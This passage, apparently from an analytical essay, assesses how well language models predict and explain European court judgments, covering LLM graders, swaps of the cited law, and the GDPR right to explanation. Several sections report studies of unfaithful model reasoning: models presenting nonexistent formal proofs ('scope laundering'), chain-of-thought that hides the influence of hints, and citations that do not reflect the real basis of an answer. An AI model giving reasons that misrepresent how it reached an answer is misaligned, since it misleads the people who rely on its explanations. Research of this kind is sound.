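2. **Lawfulness:** Did the restriction have a basis in national law? If not, there is a violation.
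3. **Legitimate aim:** Did it serve one of the listed aims, such as national security or preventing crime? If not, there is a violation.
4. **Necessity:** Was it necessary in a democratic society? The court considers whether the state's reasons were relevant and sufficient, and whether the measure was proportionate to its aim. If it was not necessary, there is a violation.

An IRAC analysis always continues to its conclusion, but here any of the first three answers can decide the case. A reader can therefore check whether the prediction follows from the steps.

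Raina and colleagues tried three prompts. The first asked for an assessment by the court's standards without explaining them. The second set out the four steps as written by a legal expert. The third had the model read the court's official guide to Article 10, derive a strategy from it and apply it.

As printed, the last step of the expert's prompt reverses the legal test: it says to predict a violation if the interference can be defended as necessary. Following that step would have made most predictions wrong, yet GPT-5.4 got 77 per cent right. Either the mistake is only in the printed version, or GPT-5.4 didn't follow the instruction and used what it had learned about the law in training.

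### Better explanations, no better predictions

Three senior law students trained in the court's case law graded the answers. For each case, they read the facts, the court's assessment and two of the model's three answers. They recorded which steps each answer included and rated how comprehensive each step was compared with the court's version, from 1 to 5, with 0 for a missing step. They also rated how concise each answer was. In all, they graded 60 answers to 22 different cases.

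GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro served as LLM judges (language models that grade in place of people) and followed the same instructions. All three are much newer than the models that had agreed poorly with an expert about highlighted fragments.

| Prompt | Steps present, students (%) | Comprehensiveness, students | Comprehensiveness, LLM judges | Correct predictions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
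| No guidance | 96 | 3.95 | 3.61 | 82 |
| Expert's steps | 100 | 4.45 | 4.13 | 77 |
| Court's guide | 99 | 4.22 | 4.00 | 77 |

GPT-5.4 mostly followed the four-step test without being told to. It omitted lawfulness most often; the students found that step missing from about a tenth of the unguided answers. A missing step scores 0, so part of the expert prompt's advantage comes from more complete answers. If we count only the steps that were present, the unguided average rises to about 4.1, and the gap with the expert prompt shrinks by about a third.

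The predictions were about as accurate as always guessing "violation". The court found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so that guess would also have been right 77 per cent of the time. The unguided prompt got one more case right than the guess would have. For some countries, the guess would be right even more often. According to the European Court of Human Rights, 66 of its 74 judgments on Türkiye in 2025 found at least one violation.

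Across the 60 graded answers, comprehensiveness was only weakly correlated with a correct prediction (0.08). The average rating was 4.27 when the prediction was right and 4.20 when it was wrong. Raina and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning is almost unrelated to whether the prediction is right, but the sample is too small to be sure. Even if all 60 answers were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from −0.18 to 0.33, so the study could have missed a modest link.

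The paper calls the model's analysis "substantively shallow", but this is hard to see in these ratings. Both guided prompts averaged above 4, which means good on the students' scale. The evidence for shallowness comes from reading individual answers.

### Sixty-one pages that the prison did not assess

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tergek v. Türkiye* (2025) resembles M.'s case. Tergek, a prisoner convicted of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation, had injured his ankle and was taking a distance-learning course in real-estate management. His sister, a physiotherapist, posted him 31 pages printed from the internet, and his wife later posted 61 more. He said the pages contained course material and exercises for his ankle.

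The prison withheld both sets. A Turkish judge ruled that withholding the first set was unlawful, and Tergek received it a year late. For the second, the prison relied on an earlier decision about the general risks of internet printouts and did not address the content of the pages. The Turkish courts upheld the decision to withhold the second set.

GPT-5.4 predicted a violation under all three prompts. Its stated reasons were that the prison had in effect banned a whole category of material without examining it, and that the Constitutional Court had dismissed the complaint with a standard formula. The Strasbourg court found no violation, by four votes to three.

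The majority accepted the ban largely for practical reasons. Checking large numbers of printouts could overwhelm prison staff and the courts. Published books usually go through some review before release, but printouts do not, so outsiders could more easily hide messages in them. Prisoners also had other ways to obtain publications.

The unguided answer and the one based on the expert's steps both scored only 2 for necessity. Raina and colleagues suggest that the model lacks the court's tacit understanding that a prison needs a workable system. But paragraph 23 of the facts contains the workload argument. It summarises an earlier Constitutional Court judgment, which held that inspecting photocopies in the same way as books would place an unreasonable burden on prisons and courts. None of GPT-5.4's three answers cites that paragraph or mentions the burden.

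The model also misused a precedent. The court cites *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* to support general rules, which can be more practical than examining each case individually. The stronger the general justification for such a rule, the less weight the court gives to its effect on one person. All three of GPT-5.4's answers cite the case as authority for requiring an individual assessment. A lookup like the one in *Falkor-IRAC* would confirm that the precedent exists but would not detect the misuse.

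The wrong prediction does not by itself show bad reasoning. The three dissenting judges made many of the same points as GPT-5.4, and legal scholars criticised the majority too. Verfassungsblog's *Behind Bars, Beyond Rights* (2025) calls the majority's cautious stance "troubling", and Völkerrechtsblog's *Blanket Bans behind Bars* (2025) says the court departed from its own case law. But the dissenters also addressed the workload argument. They accepted that it was relevant but objected that the Constitutional Court had never weighed it against the prisoner's right to receive information. GPT-5.4 could have done the same, and so given a thorough analysis of necessity while still predicting a violation.

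Its treatment of lawfulness was also weak. With the expert's prompt, it wrote that its analysis "strongly supports a finding that the interference was not lawful". Such a finding should have ended the case at step 2, but the model went on to steps 3 and 4. Raina and colleagues rightly object that the court always reaches a firm conclusion on lawfulness.

Another of their criticisms seems mistaken. They say that the model relied on a Turkish ruling that the Constitutional Court later overturned, but the judgment records no reversal. The ruling concerned the first set of pages, and the Strasbourg court relied on it to declare the complaint about those pages inadmissible, because the Turkish judge had already put the matter right. GPT-5.4 did not receive this part of the judgment, and much of its analysis concerned the first set. The court dealt with step 2 in one paragraph because the parties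 agreed that the interference was lawful, but the model's input did not include that agreement either.

### Twenty-one paragraphs where the court cited thirteen

Raina and colleagues prompted GPT-5.4 to cite the numbered paragraphs of the facts, and every paragraph it cited exists. They also compared the model's citations with the court's. The F1 score was only 0.51 to 0.53, mainly because the model cited about 21 paragraphs per case and the court about 13. Of the court-cited paragraphs that the model had received, it cited 81 to 86 per cent.

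In *Tergek*, the unguided answer cites 15 paragraphs. The court cites ten, but six of these contain the government's submissions, which the model never saw. The model cites three of the other four:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{3}{15} = 0.20 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75$$

GPT-5.4 missed one paragraph, paragraph 23, which contains the workload argument. Recall counts every paragraph equally, so the score can be fairly good even when the most important paragraph is missing.

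### Agreement among judges

A grading method is reliable if different graders give the same marks, and valid if the marks measure what they are meant to measure. Graders who all reward length, for example, will agree whether or not the longer answers are better.

Raina and colleagues conclude that their LLM judges were reliable but not a valid substitute for people. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. On comprehensiveness, alpha was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. But the judges' marks correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5.

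With an alpha of 0.09, the students' average may not be a good standard. Raina and colleagues reply that nearly all the marks were at the top of the scale, so chance alone would produce high agreement and leave little agreement beyond chance, which is what alpha measures. This explanation holds for the presence of steps. Pairs of students agreed 97 per cent of the time, but because nearly every step was present, they would have agreed about 96 per cent of the time by chance, as the reported kappa of 0.14 implies.

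It works less well for comprehensiveness, where the students were within one point of each other 87 per cent of the time. If they had given marks at random, with 45 per cent fives, 35 per cent fours and 20 per cent threes, the average would be 4.25, close to the real one, and two marks would be within a point of each other 82 per cent of the time.

A different coefficient does not solve this. Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend Gwet's AC2 for bunched ratings because alpha can understate agreement. But under the version of AC2 that penalises large disagreements most, the random marks above would still score about 0.82. A high AC2 would therefore show that the students thought most answers were good, but not that they could tell better answers from worse ones, which the comparison with the LLM judges requires.

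Averaging three students' marks removes some of the noise. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one student's marks, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average, and its square root is the highest correlation that a perfect judge could expect:

$$\frac{3 \times 0.09}{1 + 2 \times 0.09} \approx 0.23 \qquad \sqrt{0.23} \approx 0.48$$

By this rough estimate, GPT-5.5's 0.33 is about two thirds of the maximum. So the bunching may explain the students' low alpha, but it does not make the comparison reliable, because the weak correlations could come from the students' marks as much as from the judges'.

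The judges' higher alpha is also hard to interpret, because reliability depends on how much the graded items differ. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports a simulation of a judge with a constant error rate of 4.72 per cent. Changing only the set of items moved one common reliability coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. In the unguided answers here, the LLM judges recorded twice as many missing steps as the students did. Each missing step counts as a 0, which would raise alpha if the judges agreed on which steps were missing. On conciseness, which has no zeros, the judges' alpha was 0.08, slightly below the students' 0.11.

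The averages are more trustworthy than the individual marks because averaging over many answers removes much of the noise. All three students and all three judges ranked the expert's prompt first and the unguided one last, so the judges were good enough to compare prompts. But the two groups disagreed about where the model was weakest: the students gave their lowest marks for necessity, while the judges were harder on legitimate aim under two of the prompts. This disagreement is better evidence against the judges than the correlations are.

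Editing the text that an LLM judge grades is a more direct test of validity. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven LLM judges this way in four domains. They scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when only the style changed, but 0.319 for responding when the substance changed.

Some legal studies are more encouraging. In *AppellateGen* (2026), an LLM judge's ratings of generated appeal judgments correlated with those of legal experts at 0.45 to 0.77. In *LEXam* (2025), a group of LLM judges graded law exam answers well enough to replace any of three experts, whose own marks had an average correlation of 0.70. In *BenGER* (2026), which covers German law, GPT-5.4-mini could stand in for a human reviewer on solutions written by people. But when the standard was a single expert's marks, it failed on solutions written by language models, which also write the explanations of predicted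 judgments.

### Grading one point at a time

A single mark for comprehensiveness leaves each grader to decide what a good answer must contain. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) asked four lawyers how they review answers and found that they typically check one assertion at a time. Their LLM judge does the same with answers to questions about contracts, labelling each assertion as correct, incorrect or irrelevant and adding any important point that is missing.

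One answer about payment terms made two correct assertions and an irrelevant one, and omitted that the supplier could suspend its services if the customer paid late. Its correctness is 2/2, or 1. Its relevance score is the F1 of its precision (2/3) and recall (2/3), which is 0.67.

On a public dataset, the correctness scores correlated at 0.70 with experts' marks, compared with about 0.20 for the best alternative. On the company's own contracts, they correlated at only 0.26. The range of answer quality may explain part of this difference, since most answers were fully correct but the researchers had added 20 wrong or partly wrong ones to the public set.

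The method also helped human graders agree on correctness. When two experts labelled separate assertions instead of using a five-point scale, their agreement rose from 0.77 to 0.88. Their agreement on relevance barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.54. Comprehensiveness is more like relevance than correctness, because the grader must decide what the answer should have included.

A reference answer can settle that in advance. In *GreekBarBench* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025), lawyers highlighted the passages in model solutions to Greek bar exam questions that a good answer must cover. Giving these highlights to LLM judges raised GPT-4.1-mini's agreement with experts from 0.72 to 0.86, but lowered Gemma 3's from 0.82 to 0.75 and GPT-4.1-nano's from 0.54 to 0.37. Raina and colleagues cite this study as showing that LLM judges match experts only with such rubrics. That claim is too strong,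 because Gemma 3 scored 0.82 without one. The agreement score compares how judges and experts rank whole models, so a high score does not mean that a judge grades single answers well.

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to predicting Korean judgments. A language model turned each judgment into a tree of issues, with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion on each. Graders then recorded whether an answer raised each issue and resolved it as the court did. Agreement (alpha) was 0.87 between two groups of lawyers and 0.62 to 0.74 between lawyers and the GPT and Gemini graders. The LLM graders also agreed with each other more when they used the tree than when they gave one overall mark out of 10, although they had the full judgment for that task too.

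These figures may be too high, because half of the total score depends on whether the final order is correct, which is easy to agree on. The LLM judges were also too lenient, accepting legal concepts that were only similar to the court's. Still, a tree for *Tergek* would probably include the burden on prison staff, so a grader would have to record that GPT-5.4 never raised it.

### Reasoning that OpenAI bills for but does not show

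All these grades cover only the text that GPT-5.4 returned. Raina and colleagues' bills show that the model first generated an average of about 1,700 to 3,600 tokens of hidden reasoning, depending on the prompt. The visible answers averaged about 1,000 to 1,300 tokens. OpenAI returns at most a summary of this reasoning, and for half of the unguided answers the summary was empty.

OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that only summaries of the models' reasoning are shown, for safety reasons. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes the same practice for Gemini and Claude. Even the full text might not be enough. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that meaningless filler tokens improved some models' accuracy by up to 13 percentage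 points, which suggests that some computation does not appear in the text.

The study therefore measures the quality of the explanations and their agreement with the court, but not their faithfulness. GPT-5.4 may have predicted a violation in *Tergek* because most Article 10 judgments find one, and then written four steps to support that prediction. It nearly found the ban unlawful but continued its analysis, which is consistent with this possibility but could also be ordinary caution.

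A researcher could test this by swapping the cited authorities, or by changing the facts to say that prison staff had read all 61 pages and found coded messages in them. If GPT-5.4 still predicted a violation after the second change, its criticism that nobody had examined the pages would not have decided its original prediction.

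## Changing the cited law to see whether the verdict follows

*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) ran a swap of this kind on smaller, open models. It kept the facts of a case, asked the model to apply a different legal provision, and checked whether the verdict changed. The edited-fact tests on Chinese criminal cases instead changed a fact and kept the law. Swapping the law also tests more than looking up a citation does, because a provision can exist and be relevant without having affected the verdict.

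Their example is close to M.'s case. Prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. The model first predicts whether this breached Article 8, then in a separate run whether it breached Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the article it names should predict a violation of Article 8 only. If it predicts a violation of both, it may be responding only to the prison's bad conduct.

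### The same facts under a different article

The procedure has four steps:

1. The prompt gives the facts and the legal question. It tells the model to reason step by step, name the law it relies on and end with a verdict in a fixed form.
2. A second prompt gives the same facts with an unrelated legal authority in place of the first.
3. The researchers compare the two verdicts.
4. After each sentence of the reasoning, a program also estimates from the model's internal state which verdict it is leaning towards.

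Sadhu and colleagues tested seven models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, using 30 cases for each comparison.

| Material | What the researchers replaced | Verdict changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases | Article of the Convention | 31 to 66 |
| US Supreme Court opinions | Subject area, such as criminal procedure | 30 to 77 |
| Confidentiality agreements | Obligation that the contract might contain | 43 to 50 |
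| Excerpts from US judgments | Name of the cited precedent | 0 to 22 |

"Authority" is a loose term for some of these. In the Supreme Court task, for instance, the model only classifies whether an opinion is mainly about a given subject.

The models named the correct authority in 67 to 100 per cent of their outputs. This was easy because the question supplied the authority and the instructions told them to name one. Most models repeated it in their opening sentence. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is a poor sign that the verdict depends on it. This is reasonable, since models that name the authority nearly every time will do so whether or not it affected the verdict. The percentages of changed verdicts are harder to interpret.

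### How often the verdict should change

Changing the cited article changes the legal question but not necessarily the correct verdict. If a state breached neither Article 8 nor Article 3, a model should answer "no violation" for both.

The two obligations had different right answers in only 12 of the 30 contracts, so a perfect reader would have changed its verdict in 40 per cent of cases. The models changed theirs in 43 to 50 per cent, which is more often than a perfect reader would, though well below their near-perfect rate of naming.

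Sadhu and colleagues recognise this problem and treat only the cases where the right answer changes as a clean test. On those 12 contracts, the models changed their verdicts 50 to 67 per cent of the time, while a perfect reader would have changed them every time. The models may have fallen short because they made other mistakes, rather than because they ignored the obligation.

A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much mistakes could explain. Suppose a model always considers the obligation in the question and answers correctly with probability $a$. When the right answers differ, its verdict changes if it gets both questions right or both wrong:

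$$P(\text{change}) = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

The models' accuracy on the contracts ranged from 57.7 to 76.7 per cent, which gives 51 to 64 per cent. Each model's observed rate is within six points of its predicted one. The same reasoning works for all 30 contracts. When the right answers are the same, the verdict changes only if the model gets exactly one of them wrong, so the overall rate is

$$0.4\,\big[a^2 + (1-a)^2\big] + 0.6\,\big[2a(1-a)\big]$$

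or 47 to 50 per cent, against the observed 43 to 50. Models that heeded every obligation but often misread the contract could therefore have produced these results.

The calculation assumes that errors on the two questions are independent. It also assumes that a model is equally accurate on both questions, and on the 12 clean contracts as on all 30. The reported accuracy appears to cover only the first question. With only 12 cases, eight changes would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 35 to 90 per cent. The close match is therefore only weak evidence that the models used the obligations, but the contract results can't establish that they didn't.

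The courts' cases are less favourable to the models. Here are the rates predicted by the same formula, beside the observed rates on cases whose right answers differ, in per cent:

| Model | Human rights, predicted | Human rights, observed | Supreme Court, predicted | Supreme Court, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80 | 48 | 72 | 33 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72 | 52 | 61 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 53 | 87 | 52 |
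| Llama-3-8B | 50 | 21 | 61 | 47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 56 | 43 | 72 | 67 |

All ten observed rates are lower than predicted, so independent errors at the reported accuracy do not explain them. But that accuracy comes from a different sample of cases, and the models may have been less accurate on these cases.

For Qwen3-8B, they must have. When the right answers differ, an unchanged verdict means that exactly one of the two answers is wrong. If only 48 per cent of verdicts change, average accuracy over both questions can be at most

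$$\frac{1 + 0.48}{2} = 0.74$$

Yet Qwen3-8B was 88.9 per cent accurate on Article 8 in the original sample. It may have applied Article 8 reliably but performed only at chance on Article 3. Its verdict would then have changed in half of the cases, close to the observed 48 per cent. Reporting accuracy separately for each article would help to show whether this is so.

Llama-3-8B's verdict changed only 21 per cent of the time, which is harder to excuse because choosing each answer by coin toss would have changed it half the time. The model may have judged the facts without regard to the article, or it may have been biased towards "no violation" whatever the article. The pairs of verdicts would show which, since a model with that bias would answer "no violation" twice in almost every case, whereas one that judges only the facts would answer "violation" twice whenever the state's conduct looks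 bad.

The Supreme Court results also suggest that the swap partly measures accuracy. In the full sample, the more accurate models changed their verdicts more often, with a correlation of 0.89 across the seven models. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, had the highest accuracy (97 per cent) and the highest rate of change (77 per cent). The human rights cases show no such pattern. Llama-3.3-70B changed 40 per cent of its verdicts in those cases, well within the range of the smaller models.

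### Baselines and open questions of law

Some verdicts would change after any alteration to the prompt, so Sadhu and colleagues reworded the Article 8 question without changing its meaning. This changed 14 to 23 per cent of the verdicts, compared with 31 to 59 per cent for the swap to Article 3. Changing the article therefore had some effect beyond that of rewording the question. Text planted in the case file could also sway the verdicts.

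In a second baseline, they replaced the article with a placeholder that has no legal standing, which changed 10 to 52 per cent of the human rights verdicts. Presumably no state can violate a provision that doesn't exist, and half of the cases were real violations of Article 8, so a model that took the replacement into account should have changed about half of its verdicts. They nevertheless treat the changes mainly as a measure of instability.

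Gemma-3-12B changed its verdict in only 3 of 30 cases. It had answered 20 of the 30 Article 8 questions correctly, so it must have found at least five real violations. If the placeholder test used the same cases and answers, Gemma also found a violation of the placeholder in at least two of those cases. This is better evidence than the average rates that the verdict doesn't depend on the cited law.

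A clean test also requires a case in which the law permits only one outcome. *Silicon Formalism* discusses an accident claim in which a judge must choose between the law of the state where both parties live and the law of the state where the accident happened. It argues that the legal standard permits either choice, though other researchers had treated the first as the only correct one. If the standard does permit either, a model could keep its verdict after a change in the facts or the governing law without having ignored the change.

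In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) deliberately chose such open questions, using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had disagreed. They kept each case fixed and varied the quality of the advocates on each side. A judge should respond to good arguments without simply siding with the better advocate, so neither a verdict that always changes nor one that never does is a good result.

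### A precedent's name may be redundant

Rates of change are lowest for the US excerpts, where the model must choose which of five holdings (the legal points that cases decided) belongs to a cited precedent. For example, an excerpt might read: "A landlord who has accepted late rent for a year cannot evict the tenant without warning. See *Smith v. Jones*, holding that ..." In this example, only one of the five options concerns late rent.

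A reader who has never heard of *Smith v. Jones* can choose the right holding from the sentence before the citation. Sadhu and colleagues replaced the precedent's name with *Doe v. Roe* and left the rest of the excerpt alone. This didn't change the right answer, so a sound reader would normally have given the same answer as before. Qwen3-8B kept its answer in all 18 usable cases, while the least stable model changed its answer in 22 per cent.

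These results could come from a model that ignores precedents, or from one that recognises the precedent but finds the same information in the surrounding text. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot distinguish between the two. Deleting the sentence about late rent before swapping the name could help to do so. If the choice then depended on the name, the model could use the precedent when the surrounding text lacked that information.

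Changing what a precedent requires is a stronger test than changing its name. The war crimes experiment in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) came closer to this stronger test, because it varied how well the lower court's decision fitted precedent. This strongly affected GPT-4o's ruling, so a model's verdict can respond to the content of the law.

FACET, a method that Jambula published in 2026, tests the model's stated reasons instead of its verdict. It changes the facts of US tort cases and checks whether the model revises its account of which factors mattered. According to Sadhu and colleagues, the models revised their accounts for moderately standard factors but not for the most standard ones. Perhaps models mention the textbook factors whatever the facts of a tort case. If so, the most familiar reasons in an explanation of a negligence claim would be the least informative about the model.

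### Reading a verdict from internal states

The swap compares only final verdicts. To find out when a model reaches its verdict, Sadhu and colleagues also used a technique called the logit lens. As a language model writes, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, the hidden state $h_t$. Its last step turns such a list into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens applies that step at the end of each sentence, even though the verdict is still some way off:

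$$P_t = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \text{LN}(h_t)\big)$$

LN rescales the numbers, $W_U$ converts them into one score per token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. For the contracts, the program compares the probabilities of "YES" and "NO". If one is at least 1.5 times the other, the program counts the more probable answer as the model's current leaning.

The commitment point is the first sentence after which the model's leaning no longer changes. If the leanings after each of six sentences are unclear, no, yes, yes, yes and yes, the commitment point is the third sentence.

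The human rights verdicts are harder to read because "VIOLATION" consists of several tokens. The program therefore takes the 200 most probable next tokens and uses keywords to sort them into those that suggest a violation and those that suggest none. It then corrects for how common some of these words are in any legal text. For Qwen3-8B, omitting this correction moved the commitment point in 8 of 30 cases, so the timing in any single case is uncertain.

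No model committed to a verdict before it first named the authority, but this is little evidence that the authority guided the decision. The models usually name the authority in their first sentence, and the program takes its first reading at the end of that sentence, so the test could hardly have detected an earlier commitment. A model that had settled on a verdict while reading the facts would have produced the same result.

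Sadhu and colleagues also counted how often a model named the authority again at or after the commitment point. On the human rights cases, the rate ranged from 20 to 70 per cent. Llama-3.3-70B changed more of its Supreme Court verdicts than any other model, but named the subject area again in only 10 per cent of cases. The two measures can differ because a model can use an article it doesn't name again, and can also repeat the name of one that plays no part in its verdict.

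A model's internal leaning can differ from its written reasoning as it works through a problem. Sadhu and colleagues report that Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine models outside law and found that the two agreed on only 61.9 per cent of steps.

In a more direct experiment, researchers could replace the model's internal numbers representing Article 8 with those for Article 3 partway through its reasoning, then let it continue. If the verdict changed, the model had been using its representation of the article. Sadhu and colleagues proposed this type of experiment, called activation patching, but did not run it.

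### Which past cases shape a prediction

A network's predictions also depend on the cases it trained on, which its output may never mention. Valvoda and Cotterell developed a way to identify these cases for predictors trained on Strasbourg judgments. In principle, one could remove a single training case, retrain the network and see how its prediction for a new case changes. Testing every training case this way would mean retraining the network more than 8,000 times.

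Influence functions estimate the effect from a single trained network. For a training case $z$ and a new case $z'$, the influence score is

$$\iota(z, z') = -\nabla \ell_{z'}(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_{z}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, and each $\nabla \ell$ describes how the error on one case changes when the parameters move slightly. $H$ describes how the slope of the total training error changes as the parameters move slightly from their trained values. The score estimates how the error on the new case would change if training gave the training case $z$ slightly more weight. A negative score means $z$ helps the network with the new case.

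Valvoda and Cotterell compared these scores with the precedents that the judges cited and with a much larger group of precedents in which applicants had claimed breaches of the same articles. They also separated precedents that the court applied, which have the same outcome as the new case, from those it distinguished, which have a different outcome.

The highest correlation was 0.18, for applied precedents in which the court had found a violation. For distinguished precedents, no correlation exceeded 0.02. Valvoda and Cotterell conclude that the networks are poor at distinguishing cases, because this requires understanding why two similar cases should end differently.

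The figure of 0.18 comes from the larger group, and most of those cases do not appear in the judgment at all. For the applied precedents that judges cited, the highest correlation was only 0.013. It would be wrong to infer that the networks neglect them in particular. A correlation with a yes/no label shrinks when there are few yeses, and there were only 2,012 pairs of cases in this cited group, compared with 643,377 in the larger one. For the same difference in average rank, rarity alone would make the correlation up to

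$$\sqrt{\frac{643{,}377}{2{,}012}} \approx 18$$

times smaller. The actual ratio is about 14, so the networks seem to favour the cited cases roughly as much as the others.

The networks that predicted better did not agree more closely with the judges. The network with the lowest F1 (0.64) had an overall correlation of 0.137, and the one with the highest (0.68) had 0.085. Four networks are too few to establish a general pattern, but a developer who chose the most accurate one would have ended up with one of the two with the weakest links to precedent.

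The comparison measures agreement with the court, but the influence scores estimate what the predictor depends on, so researchers could also use them to test a written citation. If a model justified its prediction by naming a past judgment, a researcher could check whether that judgment had an unusually strong influence on the prediction. This requires access to the model and its training data, which users of a commercial model do not have.

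### Reasons that entail the answer

A verdict can depend on a legal text without following from it. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether statements follow from clauses in confidentiality agreements. Under its definition, taken from formal logic, a statement $H$ follows from a clause $P$ if $P$ cannot be true while $H$ is false. $P$ contradicts $H$ if they cannot both be true. Otherwise, the right label is "neutral".

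This standard is stricter than legal practice. For example, one clause limits the use of confidential information to the purpose for which a party disclosed it. A lawyer might infer that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. Wang and colleagues label this inference neutral, because it assumes that the agreement states the purpose. When they checked an existing dataset by this standard, they changed 109 labels, 89 of them to neutral. Even their annotators agreed only 81 per cent of the time, and most of the disagreements were over which assumptions a reader could make.

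Five language models then classified such statements in several ways. In the simplest, the model answered directly. In another, it translated the clause and the statement into logical formulas, and a separate program called a solver checked whether one followed from the other. In a third, the model itself reported what the solver would conclude from the formulas.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy was 63.1 per cent for direct answers, 74.5 per cent for the solver and 83.0 per cent when Claude replaced the solver. But language models used in place of the solver often labelled a statement as following from the clause, or contradicting it, when the solver had returned "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". Its rate ranged from 15.3 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B, though Qwen's rate was 28.6 per cent when invalid inputs were excluded.

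In these cases the answer may be right, but the formal proof presented as its basis does not exist. A lawyer who saw the formulas and the verdict would think that the formulas had produced the verdict. The gap can also come from a poor translation. If the formulas leave out an assumption that any lawyer would accept, the solver's result will be too cautious, and a model that reasons informally may reach the better answer.

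A valid proof would not establish that the model used it to reach the verdict. A model could choose its verdict from the type of contract and then find a clause that entails it. The argument would pass Wang and colleagues' test, but swapping in a different clause might show that the verdict stays the same.

### Step-by-step reasoning outside law

These problems also occur outside legal models. *Correctness Is Not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation* examined systems that look up documents and cite them in their answers. Up to 57 per cent of the citations were unfaithful, meaning that the system cited a document to support what it had already learned in training, without relying on the document itself.

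*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives four necessary conditions for step-by-step reasoning to be a faithful explanation. Each step should affect the conclusion, the conclusion should depend on the stated reasoning, the text should include every important cause, and the reasoning should be sound. Swapping the cited authorities mainly tests the first two. The fourth is questionable because, in M.'s case, an explanation that truthfully reported the confusion between a doctor and a lawyer over the title "Dr" would be faithful but unsound. Barez and colleagues accept that a model can reason badly, yet they require a faithful explanation to be sound.

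One example comes from research that traced a model's internal computations. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that ended in 4, but the trace showed that it had started from the hint and chosen an intermediate value that would lead to 4.

Barez and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on step-by-step reasoning. In 21.7 per cent of them, a central claim relied on the written steps reflecting the model's actual reasoning. The same was true of 3 of the 13 papers on law and finance, but that sample is too small to compare the field with others.

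Researchers can also use hints to count undisclosed influences. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) put six types of hint into 498 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 12 open reasoning models. Whenever a hint changed a model's answer, he checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's type and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

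The figures depend partly on the method used for checking. Young used three automatic methods to classify the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that such tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness. A model might use a hint only to confirm an answer it was already considering, in which case its reasoning could be incomplete but not false.

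By a simple keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Someone who sees only the final answer, as Raina and colleagues did with GPT-5.4, could therefore miss an influence that the model had discussed in its hidden reasoning.

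## What European law asks of an explanation

A person disadvantaged by an automated decision may have a legal right to learn how the program reached it. The leading European ruling on this right is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), from February 2025. It concerns credit scoring, so applying it to programs that predict court decisions is an argument by analogy.

### A high rating and a refused contract

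A mobile phone operator in Austria, relying on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The customer, called CK in the case, asked how the assessment worked. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

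The company told CK very little, and some of it seems to have been false. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, his advisory opinion on the case, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) recounts that the information gave her a particularly high credit rating. But according to the profile behind the refusal, she could not afford even €10 a month, so the company had explained a result that the program never produced.

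An Austrian court decided in 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, refused because it thought CK already knew enough. She challenged the refusal in the Vienna administrative court. The court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed her own data, the formula that turned them into a score, and an explanation of how each value counted toward it. To check that the company was telling the truth, the expert also wanted at least 25 other people's profiles, calculated by the same rule at about the same time. But the company said the algorithm was a trade secret, and the profiles were other people's personal data. The Vienna court therefore asked the EU's highest court, in Luxembourg, what Article 15 requires.

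The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. According to the Court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how it used them. The Court's case-law digest says that neither the algorithm nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

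A company that invokes a trade secret must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a rule.

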